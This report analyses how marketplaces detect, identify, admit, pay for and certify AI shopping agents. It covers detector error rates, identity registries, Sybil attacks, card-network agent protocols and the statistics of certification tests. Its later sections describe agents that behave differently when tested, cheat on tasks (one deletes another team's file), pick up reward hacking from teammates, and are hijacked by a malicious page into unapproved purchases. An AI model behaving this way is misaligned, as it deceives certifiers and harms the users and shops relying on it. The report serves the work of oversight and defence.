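Behaviour was the strongest signal in *FP-Agent*. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement scored above 0.999 on the three tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. A real shop has many pages that no training set covers, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well the classifier would work there. Behaviour also takes time to observe. Accuracy levelled off after about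 a minute with both kinds of evidence and about three minutes with behaviour alone, and an agent that needs only one page will have left by then.

All the human participants were undergraduates, and mouse movement was one of the best ways to tell them from agents. A classifier that relies on mouse movement might misclassify disabled shoppers who navigate by keyboard as agents.

Another problem with older detectors is that they sort visitors into only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four types of model to do this, and three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of real agent sessions as human. Adding an "agent" category eliminated this error in the laboratory. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent recordings came from Claude filling in forms, reading pages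 and scrolling, so some of the measured difference between humans and agents may be due to the different tasks.

Tools that sites already use may do worse than either classifier. *FP-Agent* reports that the AI-blocking options in Cloudflare's free service fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the service probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

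### Why so many flagged visitors are human

A detector with low error rates can still flag a lot of people, because most visitors are people. A hypothetical shop has 100,000 sessions in a month, 5% of them from undeclared agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the humans, so it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 agents and 1,900 of the 95,000 people. About 30% of the 6,400 flagged sessions are human.

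In general, if agents make up a share *p* of sessions and the detector flags a share *d* of agents and *f* of humans, the human share of flagged sessions is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]

The table changes one number at a time, with 90% of agents caught in every row.

| Agents among 100,000 sessions (invented) | Humans wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of those flagged |
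|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 5% | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 30% |
| 20% | 2% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 4,500 | 190 | 4% |

Most of the visitors a detector flags are human when agents are rare, but few are when agents are common. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a shop that doesn't know what share of its sessions come from agents. The shop can estimate that share from the percentage of sessions flagged if it trusts the detector's two error rates. For example, if a detector flags 90% of agent sessions, 2% of human sessions, and 6.4% of sessions overall, the estimated share is (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 5%.

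Catching more agents would barely help the shoppers. If a detector found all 5,000 agents but still flagged 2% of humans, humans would still make up 28% of those flagged. Reducing false flags helps far more, and requiring a second test is one way to do it. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only 38 humans would fail both, along with 4,050 agents. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a person with unusual software may also have unusual habits.

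Whether the shop should block flagged visitors depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a human session is worth $3 to the shop, blocking everyone flagged would cost it $5,700 in lost human sessions. To make up for that, blocking the 4,500 agent sessions would have to prevent an average of at least $1.27 of harm per session. An agent comparing prices probably does no harm. The shop therefore has better reason to ask flagged visitors to sign in than to refuse them service, at least until a visitor breaks its rules.

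### Tying an agent to someone accountable

A shop may be able to detect that a visitor is software, and perhaps which product it is, but not who should pay for any damage. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the missing step *identity binding*, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road.

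Ordinary accounts already link some agents to their users. When Muse signs in to a shop with its user's account, the shop can attribute the order to that account. But many accounts identify the user only by a pseudonym, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for two agents that deal with each other directly. More than one party may also be responsible. If an employee's agent causes harm at work, the employee, the manager who reviewed its actions and the employer could all be partly to blame.

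Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more complete design, which came out of a workshop in August. A principal registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives an identifier, which the agent shows to the parties it deals with. The identifier doesn't reveal a name, but if something goes wrong, those parties can ask the registry to trace the agent to a legal person. Hadfield and colleagues cite a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that were eventually traced to OpenAI. An attacker that hid the evidence of its activity would be much harder to find.

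The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, including the models it uses, its provider, its principal, and its permissions. This would supply the information about the model and the user's consent that a Web Bot Auth signature lacks, though a counterparty would still need some reason to believe the entries. The counterparty could check as much as the transaction justified, perhaps confirming only that an identifier exists for a small purchase but asking for proof of authorisation for a large transfer.

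The proposal needs no new law or government body, so it can start quickly. But because it is voluntary, operators who profit from fraud will stay out unless gatekeepers require an identifier for something those operators want.

### Copies and forks

Identity systems for people rely on each person remaining a single individual, but an operator can clone an agent into identical copies, fork it into versions that develop differently, or merge it with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to record which agent came from which.

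Chan and colleagues distinguish an *agent instance*, a running copy with its own user, history and tools, from the software it shares with other instances. Two instances of the same product can deserve different treatment, because one may work for a fraudster and the other for an honest shopper. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't distinguish them if the operator signs for both with the same key. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents an operator wants to tell apart.

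Copying also complicates spending limits and reputation records. Suppose a marketplace lets each agent spend $500 a day, and a principal runs ten copies of one agent. The copies can spend $5,000 a day in total if the limit applies to each instance, but only $500 if it applies to the principal. Reputation has a similar problem. A fork could inherit a good record and then behave differently, and a principal could delete a copy with a bad record and start a clean one. This is another reason to attach limits and penalties to the principal, and to use the instance's identifier only to identify which copy did what.

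### Identities that cost nothing

Attaching limits to principals works only if one person cannot easily pose as many. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. If a shop lets each buyer hold two handbags in a cart, someone with 100 free identities can hold 200. Ratings fail in the same way, because a dishonest seller can create fake customers who rate it highly.

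Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how misleading a count of free identities can be. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found its database open to the internet and counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register agents in a loop because the site did not limit how fast people could create accounts. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli calling the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

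The average does not show how the agents were distributed, and a few owners may have held most of them. The 17,000 figure counts owner accounts, and one person could have opened several. Running 88 agents is not an attack in itself, and Wiz did not report that owners used them to rig votes. But the number of agents was almost useless for estimating the number of independent participants, and a marketplace that counted each agent's vote or review equally would have been easy to manipulate.

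The same database exposed the tokens agents used to prove their identity. Anyone who found an agent's token could post as that agent, even if it had one of the highest reputation scores. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that weak verification and poor key management made impersonation possible on a large scale. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's report. A good record is worthless as evidence if strangers can invent or steal one, so a reputation system needs protection against both.

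Charging for identities discourages Sybil attacks only if the fee exceeds what a fake identity earns before the marketplace removes it. A $5 fee would make fraud unprofitable if a fake reviewer earned $2 in total before removal, but not if it earned $2 a week and the marketplace took a month to notice. Honest newcomers would pay the fee in both cases. Web Bot Auth provides little protection against Sybil attacks, because an operator can publish keys at as many addresses as it likes.

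### Privacy and self-hosted agents

Identification has drawbacks for people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might reasonably want an agent to look up a medical product without giving their name. Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity and lets sites link an agent's requests. They suggest that a key should represent a company or a role rather than an individual.

That advice protects the users of a large service. If Meta signed for all of Muse's users with one key, a site could not tell from the signature which of them had sent a request. But a person who runs an agent from a personal domain is its only user, so the signature points to that person on every site the agent visits. Sites that compared their records could reconstruct much of the person's browsing. Changing the address often would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of signing, which is to let sites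 recognise the agent.

Signing is also a heavier burden for small operators. Someone who hosts an agent at home has to obtain a domain, keep a directory online, sign each request and replace the keys periodically. A large company does this once for millions of users. Even after the home operator has done this work, a shop that doesn't know the domain has little reason to trust it. The working group's charter requires it to consider the burden on bot operators and the effects on the openness of the web, but the guidance document that would address them is not due until August.

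Registries create a different risk because they collect the names that everyone else has agreed not to see. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold the most sensitive records in escrow and release them only through due process after an agent has caused harm. They also want stricter requirements when the stakes are higher, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash.

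Their identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing web login systems means that each site sees a different identifier for the same user, so sites can't combine their records to track someone. For the same reason, two marketplaces could not tell that the same principal had cheated both of them unless the registry told them.

Another remedy is a credential that reveals only one fact. Chan and colleagues give the example of proving that a real person is responsible for an agent without identifying that person. An issuer might check each person once and give them a single credential. The person's agent could then prove cryptographically to a shop that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. If the proof also produced a code that was always the same at that shop but different at every other, the shop could limit each person to one account without learning any names.

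Such a credential would have stopped one person from filling Moltbook with seemingly independent accounts, provided people did not sell or lend theirs. It would not help a buyer who wants a refund from a fraudulent seller, because nobody could find the seller. That buyer needs a registry with escrow, or a seller who has already given the marketplace a name.

A marketplace has a much stronger case for identifying the person behind an agent at checkout than on a product page. A shopper who orders a parcel usually gives a name, an address and a payment card anyway, so linking the agent to that person reveals little more. An agent that only reads public listings can do limited harm, and capping its requests may prevent most of that harm without identifying anyone.

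## Setting conditions for entry and payment

A marketplace cannot force an operator to promise anything, but it can deny entry or payment to agents that do not meet its conditions, even if their operators never agreed to its protocol. For example, a shop can require visitors to sign in before checkout, and a card network can decline payments from agents it has not approved.

How much a gatekeeper can demand depends on how easily the agent could get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose an operator earns *v* by going through the gate and *u* by the best route around it. A condition costs the operator *k*, which includes any profit it gives up by behaving. The operator will accept the condition if

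*k* ≤ *v* − *u*

Suppose a shopping agent earns $3 an order through a shop's approved checkout and $2.50 through an ordinary browser. Because the checkout earns 50 cents more, the operator will accept a condition that costs 40 cents an order but will go back to the browser if it costs 60 cents.

### Logins, listings and extensions

A login gives the shop an account it can limit or close. The shop can ask for a phone number and agreement to its terms before opening the account, and can cap what each account may order. After that it often checks only a password, so an agent that has its user's password can log in as easily as the user. Business Standard describes a July 2026 IETF draft that would let users give an agent limited permissions and withdraw them later, without exposing their passwords. A shop could then let the agent fill a cart but not change the delivery address. An agent can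 skip the login if it needs only public pages or if the shop allows guest checkout.

Listings matter most to agents that sell, because they need buyers to find them. The marketplace can ask for a company name, a tax number and a bank account, and check them against outside records before it publishes the listing. The checks have to identify the people behind the company, because if an agent's chain of authority starts with a shell company, its credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody", as Birch (2026) puts it in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*. A seller that refuses the checks can still trade on its own website, but it loses the marketplace's customers.

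Registries of *agent extensions* control what an agent can do. An extension is an add-on that lets an agent perform new actions, such as reading files or sending messages, with its user's permissions. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) says that in February the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious extensions on OpenClaw's public marketplace. Some of them delivered software that steals passwords.

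Bouzoukas wants registries to verify each publisher's signature, disclose what an extension can access, and restrict risky actions by default. They should also keep activity records that users can read, be able to disable an extension quickly, and remove abusive ones within a stated time and notify the people affected. Disabling is probably the hardest, because removing an extension from the list doesn't affect copies people have already installed. Users can also bypass the registry. For example, Visa, the card network, offers developers an extension that helps coding agents work with its systems, and its instructions include copying the files from a public code repository.

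### How an agent pays through Visa

Payment is the strongest control on agents that buy, since few shops hand over goods without it and a handful of networks handle most card payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025 as part of its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme for agents, lets a shop recognise an approved agent.

1. The operator applies to Visa. It supplies a business identifier, registers the agent, and works through a test environment and a certification environment. Visa has to approve each move, including the last one to live payments.
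2. The shopper adds a card. Where the bank wants proof that the card is theirs, the shopper supplies it, for example with a one-time code. Visa then issues a *token*, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use. The shopper also sets up a *passkey*, a login secret stored on their own device.
3. The agent visits a shop and signs its requests, in a format aligned with Web Bot Auth. The signed data cover what the agent intends to do and whether the shopper already has an account there. The shop, or the infrastructure company that handles its traffic, checks the signature with the agent's public key.
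4. The shopper chooses a product and approves the purchase with the passkey.
5. The agent requests payment credentials for that shop and that amount. Visa compares the request with the instruction the shopper approved.
6. The agent enters the credentials in the shop's guest checkout, or sends them through an interface for software if the shop has one.
7. The shop requests the money in the usual way, and Visa compares this request with the agent's.

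Suppose a shopper approves $80 for a pair of shoes, and a malicious web page then tricks the agent into trying to buy a $300 gift card from another seller. The request fails at step 5 because neither the seller nor the amount matches what the shopper approved. If the page instead tricks the agent into buying fake shoes for $80 from the approved shop, the request can pass every check.

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, is similar but requires very little work from the shop. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can pay, as Fourez (2025) explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. The infrastructure company in front of the shop's website checks the agent's Web Bot Auth signature, so the shop needs no new code. The agent then enters a one-time code in the card fields of the existing checkout form. Shops that build a closer connection can also receive the contents of the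 basket, the spending limit and how long the shopper's permission lasts. The shop can use this record if the shopper later disputes the purchase.

### Paying with an ordinary card number

An agent that has its user's card number can type it into a checkout form without joining either scheme. The networks have begun to forbid this, at least in writing. Since April 2026, Visa's public rules have required identity checks and Visa's own token for agent payments, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons. Mastercard states on its website that "Only registered agents can transact", but FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules.

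A network can apply such a rule only to payments it recognises as an agent's. Banks catch some of these by accident, because their standard online check, 3-D Secure, requires extra proof when signals such as typing rhythm or network address look wrong. An agent running in a data centre often fails this check, and FBT Gibbons notes that it cannot receive the text message containing the code it needs to pass. An agent on the shopper's own laptop will usually get through if the shopper is there to give it the code.

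The networks can also make registration more valuable. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. That raises *v* without requiring anyone to detect unregistered agents. At present, *v* is probably small for most operators. Visa's July 2026 announcement of live agent purchases in Europe involved more than 30 banks and other card issuers but only four merchants, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish.

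### "Know Your Agent"

An operator that wants its agent to pay everywhere currently has to satisfy each network separately. On 10 September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ wallet network, announced joint work on a framework called Know Your Agent. The name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) sets out three parts:

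- **Traceability.** Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- **Certification.** Each agent undergoes assessment against shared security and behaviour requirements.
- **Monitoring.** The networks keep evaluating each agent from its identity and its transactions.

Because of the "or" in the traceability requirement, a network might know which company runs an agent but not whom the agent acts for, which a cheated seller may need to know. The companies also keep their own verification and approval processes, so any of them could still refuse an agent that met the shared requirements.

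Vaughn (2026) points out in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the announcement contained no specifications, governance arrangements or timeline. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has separately published a draft framework and may add a marker showing that an agent took part in a transaction. The marker would help banks apply different limits to agents, but only when the agent's operator or the shop supplies it.

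### Why India paused its protocol

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the UPI payments system, planned to launch its own Unified Agentic Protocol on the day of that announcement. The protocol would register agents, verify them and authorise them to pay. Late the night before, NPCI told the industry that the launch was on hold. The protocol needs clearance from the central bank, according to five people who spoke to Kawale (2026) for *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*. The outstanding work concerned user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and governance standards. One of the five said that existing guidelines assume a human user and that agents need their own enforceable guidelines. NPCI did not respond to Kawale's questions.

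The liability question is hard because the protocol would let agents make small payments without asking the user each time. The protocol would probably build on an existing feature that lets customers set money aside for several later payments, Apetrei reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026). Banks currently limit the amount to about $105 for up to 90 days. This limit caps the loss but does not determine who bears it. Sakhuja argues in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* that a registry can identify the agent that acted without settling who is responsible. She also proposes that users limit an agent's purpose, merchants and duration. According to Kawale's earlier report, *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (2026), NPCI could not check the purpose itself because its design keeps it from seeing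 what people buy.

Agents in India could still make payments during the pause. By 24 November, while NPCI was still building the protocol, the payments company Cashfree had launched a prepaid wallet for agents, and more than 100 agent and bot builders had connected to it. Kawale (2026) reports in *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* that users load money and set a budget, and that agents can so far pay only bills. Cashfree holds a central bank licence for prepaid payments, so here too, agents paying without the protocol faced limits.

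### Systems that anyone can join

The payment protocol x402 requires only that the agent pay in a *stablecoin* (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value). The agent needs no approval from a card network. FBT Gibbons stresses that buyers also lose the card networks' protections, because x402 payments settle at once and nobody has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do so only at the request of a government or the police.

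ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It does for identity roughly what x402 does for payment. One registry gives each agent an identifier and points to a file describing it, another collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of outside checks. Anyone who pays the blockchain's transaction fee can register, and no administrator vets applicants.

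A shop can still use ERC-8004 to control entry, for example by admitting only agents that have passed a check by a validator it trusts. It should be much more careful with the feedback, which is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

Open systems limit the conditions that closed ones can impose, because they raise *u*. An operator that finds Visa's conditions too burdensome can switch to x402, but only for sellers that accept it. These may include other agents selling data, but not a shoe shop that takes only cards. Stablecoin payments can also carry conditions. Under Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, a business sets a spending limit for a verified agent and can fund it from a stablecoin wallet, and the authorisation is recorded on a blockchain.

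### Three entry policies

A shop that can verify only some agents might admit every agent, admit only the verified ones, or give unverified agents fewer rights. As an example of limited rights, Cashfree's checkout lets an agent read the order and list the ways to pay, but the agent cannot change the order and the customer has to approve the payment, according to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live* (2026).

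Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless session by an unverified agent earns a shop $2 and a harmful one costs it $20. If a share *h* of the sessions is harmful, admitting these agents pays when

2(1 − *h*) > 20*h*

which means *h* has to be below 2/22, or 9.1%. In general, if a harmless session earns *e* and a harmful one costs *L*, the threshold is *e* / (*e* + *L*).

Capping what an unverified agent can spend raises the threshold only if the cap cuts losses by a larger proportion than earnings. If a cap reduces the cost of a harmful session to $8 but also turns away some large honest orders, so that a harmless session earns $1.50, the threshold rises to 1.5/9.5, or 15.8%. If harmless sessions earned only 50 cents under the cap, the threshold would fall to 5.9%, below its level without a cap.

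The table gives the shop's result for every 1,000 unverified sessions, using the $8 and $1.50 figures for the cap.

| Harmful share (invented) | Full rights | With the cap | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,560 | $1,310 | $0 |
| 6% | $680 | $930 | $0 |
| 12% | −$640 | $360 | $0 |
| 20% | −$2,400 | −$400 | $0 |

The shop does best by granting full rights when less than 4% of sessions are harmful, applying the cap when the share is between 4% and 15.8%, and refusing agents above that. But it has to estimate this share, *h*, for agents it knows little about. With the cap, each mistake it makes while learning *h* costs $8 instead of $20.

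The cap also changes the share of unverified sessions that are harmful, and the choice of policy depends on that share. Suppose 60 of 1,000 unverified sessions are harmful. The cap gives honest operators a reason to get verified. Once operators responsible for 80% of the harmless sessions have done so, 188 harmless sessions and the same 60 harmful ones remain unverified. The harmful share has then risen from 6% to 24%, and refusing unverified agents becomes the better policy. A shop that starts with limited access may therefore end up admitting only verified agents, but it will have given honest operators time to qualify.

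A shop that refuses unverified agents will still admit those it mistakes for people, so refusal earns less than the zero in the table if harmful agents are good at hiding. The shop also counts only its own losses. If buyers or other sellers bear $15 of each $20 loss, the shop's threshold for full rights is 2/7, or 28.6%, and it will admit agents that do more harm than good overall. A regulator has most reason to intervene when others bear the losses in this way.

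### Harm that moves elsewhere

A gate may send harmful agents to a market without one. The harm it prevents then depends on how well they do there. If a scam that cost buyers $1,000 a week at a gated shop moves to a smaller site and costs buyers $300 a week, the gate has prevented $700 of weekly harm (again, invented figures), though the shop's records would show a drop of the full $1,000. Gates at payment networks are harder to escape than gates at single shops, because an agent that changes shops often still needs the same cards.

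### Small and self-hosted developers

Visa's conditions suit companies. Its registration form requires a legal name, a public website, and either a business number, such as a tax registration, or an existing relationship with a bank that handles card payments for merchants. Someone who runs an agent at home for their own shopping may not be able to meet these requirements. Visa lets an "enabler" hold the Visa identifier and manage onboarding and certification for smaller providers, which spares them much of the technical work. But the enabler must submit the same kinds of business details for each provider it registers.

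Shutting such a person out is a false exclusion. Limited access would be better than refusal, because a person with one agent and a $50 cap can do little damage. Bouzoukas similarly argues that minimum standards for extension registries protect established companies when compliance becomes a proprietary badge, but that small registries can meet basic duties that any independent reviewer can verify.

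### Gatekeepers that compete with the agents they judge

Amazon had a commercial reason to block Muse, whatever the merits of its security complaints. It has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a feature called Buy for Me that buys from other companies' websites. It also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for prominent places in its search results, and outside agents that ignore those places make them less valuable. Mobile Dev Memo's *Agentic commerce is a mirage* argues that large retail platforms prefer to add their own agents, whose screens they control and can fill with advertising.

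Amazon's stated objections to Muse concern notice, identification and stored passwords. In its earlier dispute with Perplexity, Amazon also argued that an outside agent could degrade the shopping experience. These concerns are reasonable, and a shop with no advertising might share them. But identification alone would probably not get an agent in, since Amazon's robots.txt bars every agent it names. Amazon's talks with Meta have also been mostly about search results and advertising. The evidence suggests that Amazon is motivated both by its stated concerns and by advertising, and an outsider cannot tell which would have been enough by itself.

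The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp, as Rinehart (2026) recounts in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* treats it as an open question whether a platform violates antitrust law by systematically favouring its own agent, or whether several platforms do so by blocking outsiders together.

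Payment networks compete less obviously with agents, but they can still be opaque. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that when Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, it would not say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually took, and it gave no details of its criteria or any fees. Without that information, a rejected developer would have found it hard to show that Visa had treated it unfairly.

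Publishing that information is the obvious first safeguard. A gatekeeper should also apply the same criteria to its own agents, give written reasons for each refusal, and let the operator appeal to someone whose pay does not depend on advertising or sales. An independent reviewer could then sample the files and compare rejected agents with admitted ones that had similar records. Appeals need a deadline, because a small developer can run out of money while it waits. While an appeal is pending, the gatekeeper can admit the agent under a low spending cap, unless it has evidence of serious harm.

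## Certifying agents and keeping certificates valid

A marketplace rarely has the time or skill to examine every agent that wants to enter, so it may rely on a third party to do so. *Certification* is the third party's statement that an agent or its operator met stated requirements when examined. An agent may be running on a different model within days of passing, so the certifier has to keep checking it after the examination.

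### Choosing what to certify

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The model plans. The *harness* is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and the *scaffold* adds tools, memory and other services. The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, so a certifier has to decide how much of the agent to examine.

| What the certifier examines | What a shop learns | What the certificate leaves out |
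|---|---|---|
| Model | How the model behaved in the certifier's own harness | The product's instructions, tools and permissions |
| Agent software | How one release of the whole product behaved | Users' settings and each shop's conditions |
| Operator | Whether the company has sound procedures and a known address | What the agent does |
| Deployment | How the agent behaved with the tools and permissions it has at one marketplace | Every other marketplace |

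A shop would learn most from a certificate for each deployment, meaning one agent at one marketplace, but fifty agents at twenty marketplaces would need a thousand examinations. It is less work to certify each release of the agent software once and let each marketplace test only what is different there, such as its checkout.

### Writing requirements and grading the results

"Do not deceive buyers" is too vague to test, so a certifier needs narrower requirements, such as "State that an item is used before the buyer pays." An examiner can test this by giving a selling agent used items to sell and reading what it tells buyers. But the agent could pass and still deceive buyers by inventing a rival bidder, so it takes several narrow requirements to cover one broad norm. The certifier also needs to test agents on permitted tasks, to catch unnecessary refusals.

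Graders miss failures too. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, uses an AI model to search records of agents' actions for cheating, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found. This removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges the tool may still have missed cases.

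### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a certifier runs an agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. It is even lower at higher failure rates, so the certifier can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. For any large number of clean runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by that number.

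A 1% upper bound on the failure rate is weak protection in a busy marketplace. If the agent handles 100,000 transactions a day (an invented figure), the test cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, even zero.

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 11,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
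| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If each run cost $2 (an invented figure), the last row would cost $60,000, and the operator would have to pay that again after every major change. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%. Imperfect grading also raises the bound. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, 300 runs with no detected failures limit the rate of detectable failures to 1%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 1.25%.

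The test runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred purchases of the same pair of shoes show very little about how the agent buys medicine. Even a realistic 300-run test will probably miss a flaw that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary orders, but a fraudster who discovers the flaw can trigger it in every order they send.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real orders. Suppose an agent follows a norm whenever it detects the certifier's test shop, but breaks it in 5% of real orders. It passes all 300 test runs, so the certifier calculates a bound of 1% on its failure rate, but the agent fails 5,000 times a day. More runs make the error worse, because 30,000 clean results would lower the bound to 0.01% while the real failure rate stayed at 5%.

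An operator can deliberately program an agent to behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only during official tests. A model can also learn in training to respond differently to anything that resembles a test, without anyone intending it. The certifier can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic shops, ordinary network addresses and real payments, but it can't prove that it has removed every clue.

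Test conditions can mislead even when the agent does not recognise the test. Certifiers will usually find it easiest to test one agent at a time, but a marketplace contains many agents that can influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after they saw a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents were passing automated checks on shared work, not trading, so the percentages may not carry over to a marketplace. But a certifier that had tested these agents one by one could have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a group.

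### What Gray Swan's results could certify

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, this rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

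A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, and a marketplace could reasonably ask more questions about an agent built on the second model. Smaller differences are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't tell from this result whether the model meets a pass mark of 5%. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which improves the estimate for that scenario but provides little information about situations outside the 25. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios might cheat in up to 11% of others like them (first row of the table).

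Gray Swan could use the test to certify how often a particular model version cheated in Gray Swan's own harness and scenarios on a certain date. It could not certify a shopping agent built on that model, because the operator adds its own instructions and tools. A good result also would not certify any other property, such as resistance to hijacking, which a shop needs to know about too. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well above the best models' rates, but two of them were among the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

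Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A certifier would have to do the same, although secrecy makes it harder for a rejected operator to show that a test was unfair.

### Linking the certificate to the running agent

A useful certificate identifies what the certifier tested. It can list the model version, the software release, the tools, the permissions and a *hash* of the agent's instructions (a short code that changes if anyone edits them). It also needs an expiry date, the operator's web address, and the certifier's signature so that any alteration can be detected.

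A shop can match that web address with the one in the agent's Web Bot Auth signature. This shows that the certified operator signed the request, but the operator could be running an untested version under the same key. *Remote attestation* gives stronger evidence. A chip in the server signs a hash of the software the server has loaded, and the shop compares that hash with the one in the certificate. But many agents call a model on another company's servers, and the chip can't measure what runs there.

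Even the operator may not notice that an agent has changed. A model provider can update a model without renaming it, and a tool on an outside server can start returning different results. The certifier can require operators to use fixed model versions where providers offer them, and to report every other change.

The certifier then has to decide which changes to an agent require a new test. A new model or a tool that can spend money clearly justifies a full test. Edits to the instructions are harder to judge. In the *ScrapeBench* experiments, adding one sentence made Claude far more likely to follow a site's rules, and deleting one could presumably have the opposite effect. A short test after each edit and a full one every few months would keep costs down but might miss rare failures for weeks.

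### Testing again without warning

Covert tests address both problems, because the operator doesn't know when they will happen and the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme for such tests in an agent marketplace.

1. Testing starts once an operator's agents together complete 25 payments or 50 browser sessions within 90 days, or handle one transaction of at least $5,000. Counting by operator stops anyone from avoiding the tests by switching between agents.
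2. The marketplace opens a session separate from any customer's work. It supplies three to five turns of realistic conversation, followed by a request that the agent ought to refuse.
3. Software looks for known patterns in the response, which should settle about 80% of cases. At least three AI models vote on the rest, and the operator can appeal to a human reviewer.
4. A refusal earns full marks and a partial refusal half. The marketplace weights each test by the harm that a failure would cause, and converts the total into a score out of 100.
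5. Each month the marketplace retires its most-used prompts and adds new ones. After a major model update, the agent's score becomes provisional for 30 days.

The draft's worked example miscalculates an agent's score. It divides the agent's 9 weighted points by 12, the number of tests, for a score of 75. The draft's own formula divides by the sum of the weights, which is 10.1, for a score of 89. The scheme's top tier requires at least 80, so the mistake would keep the agent out of it.

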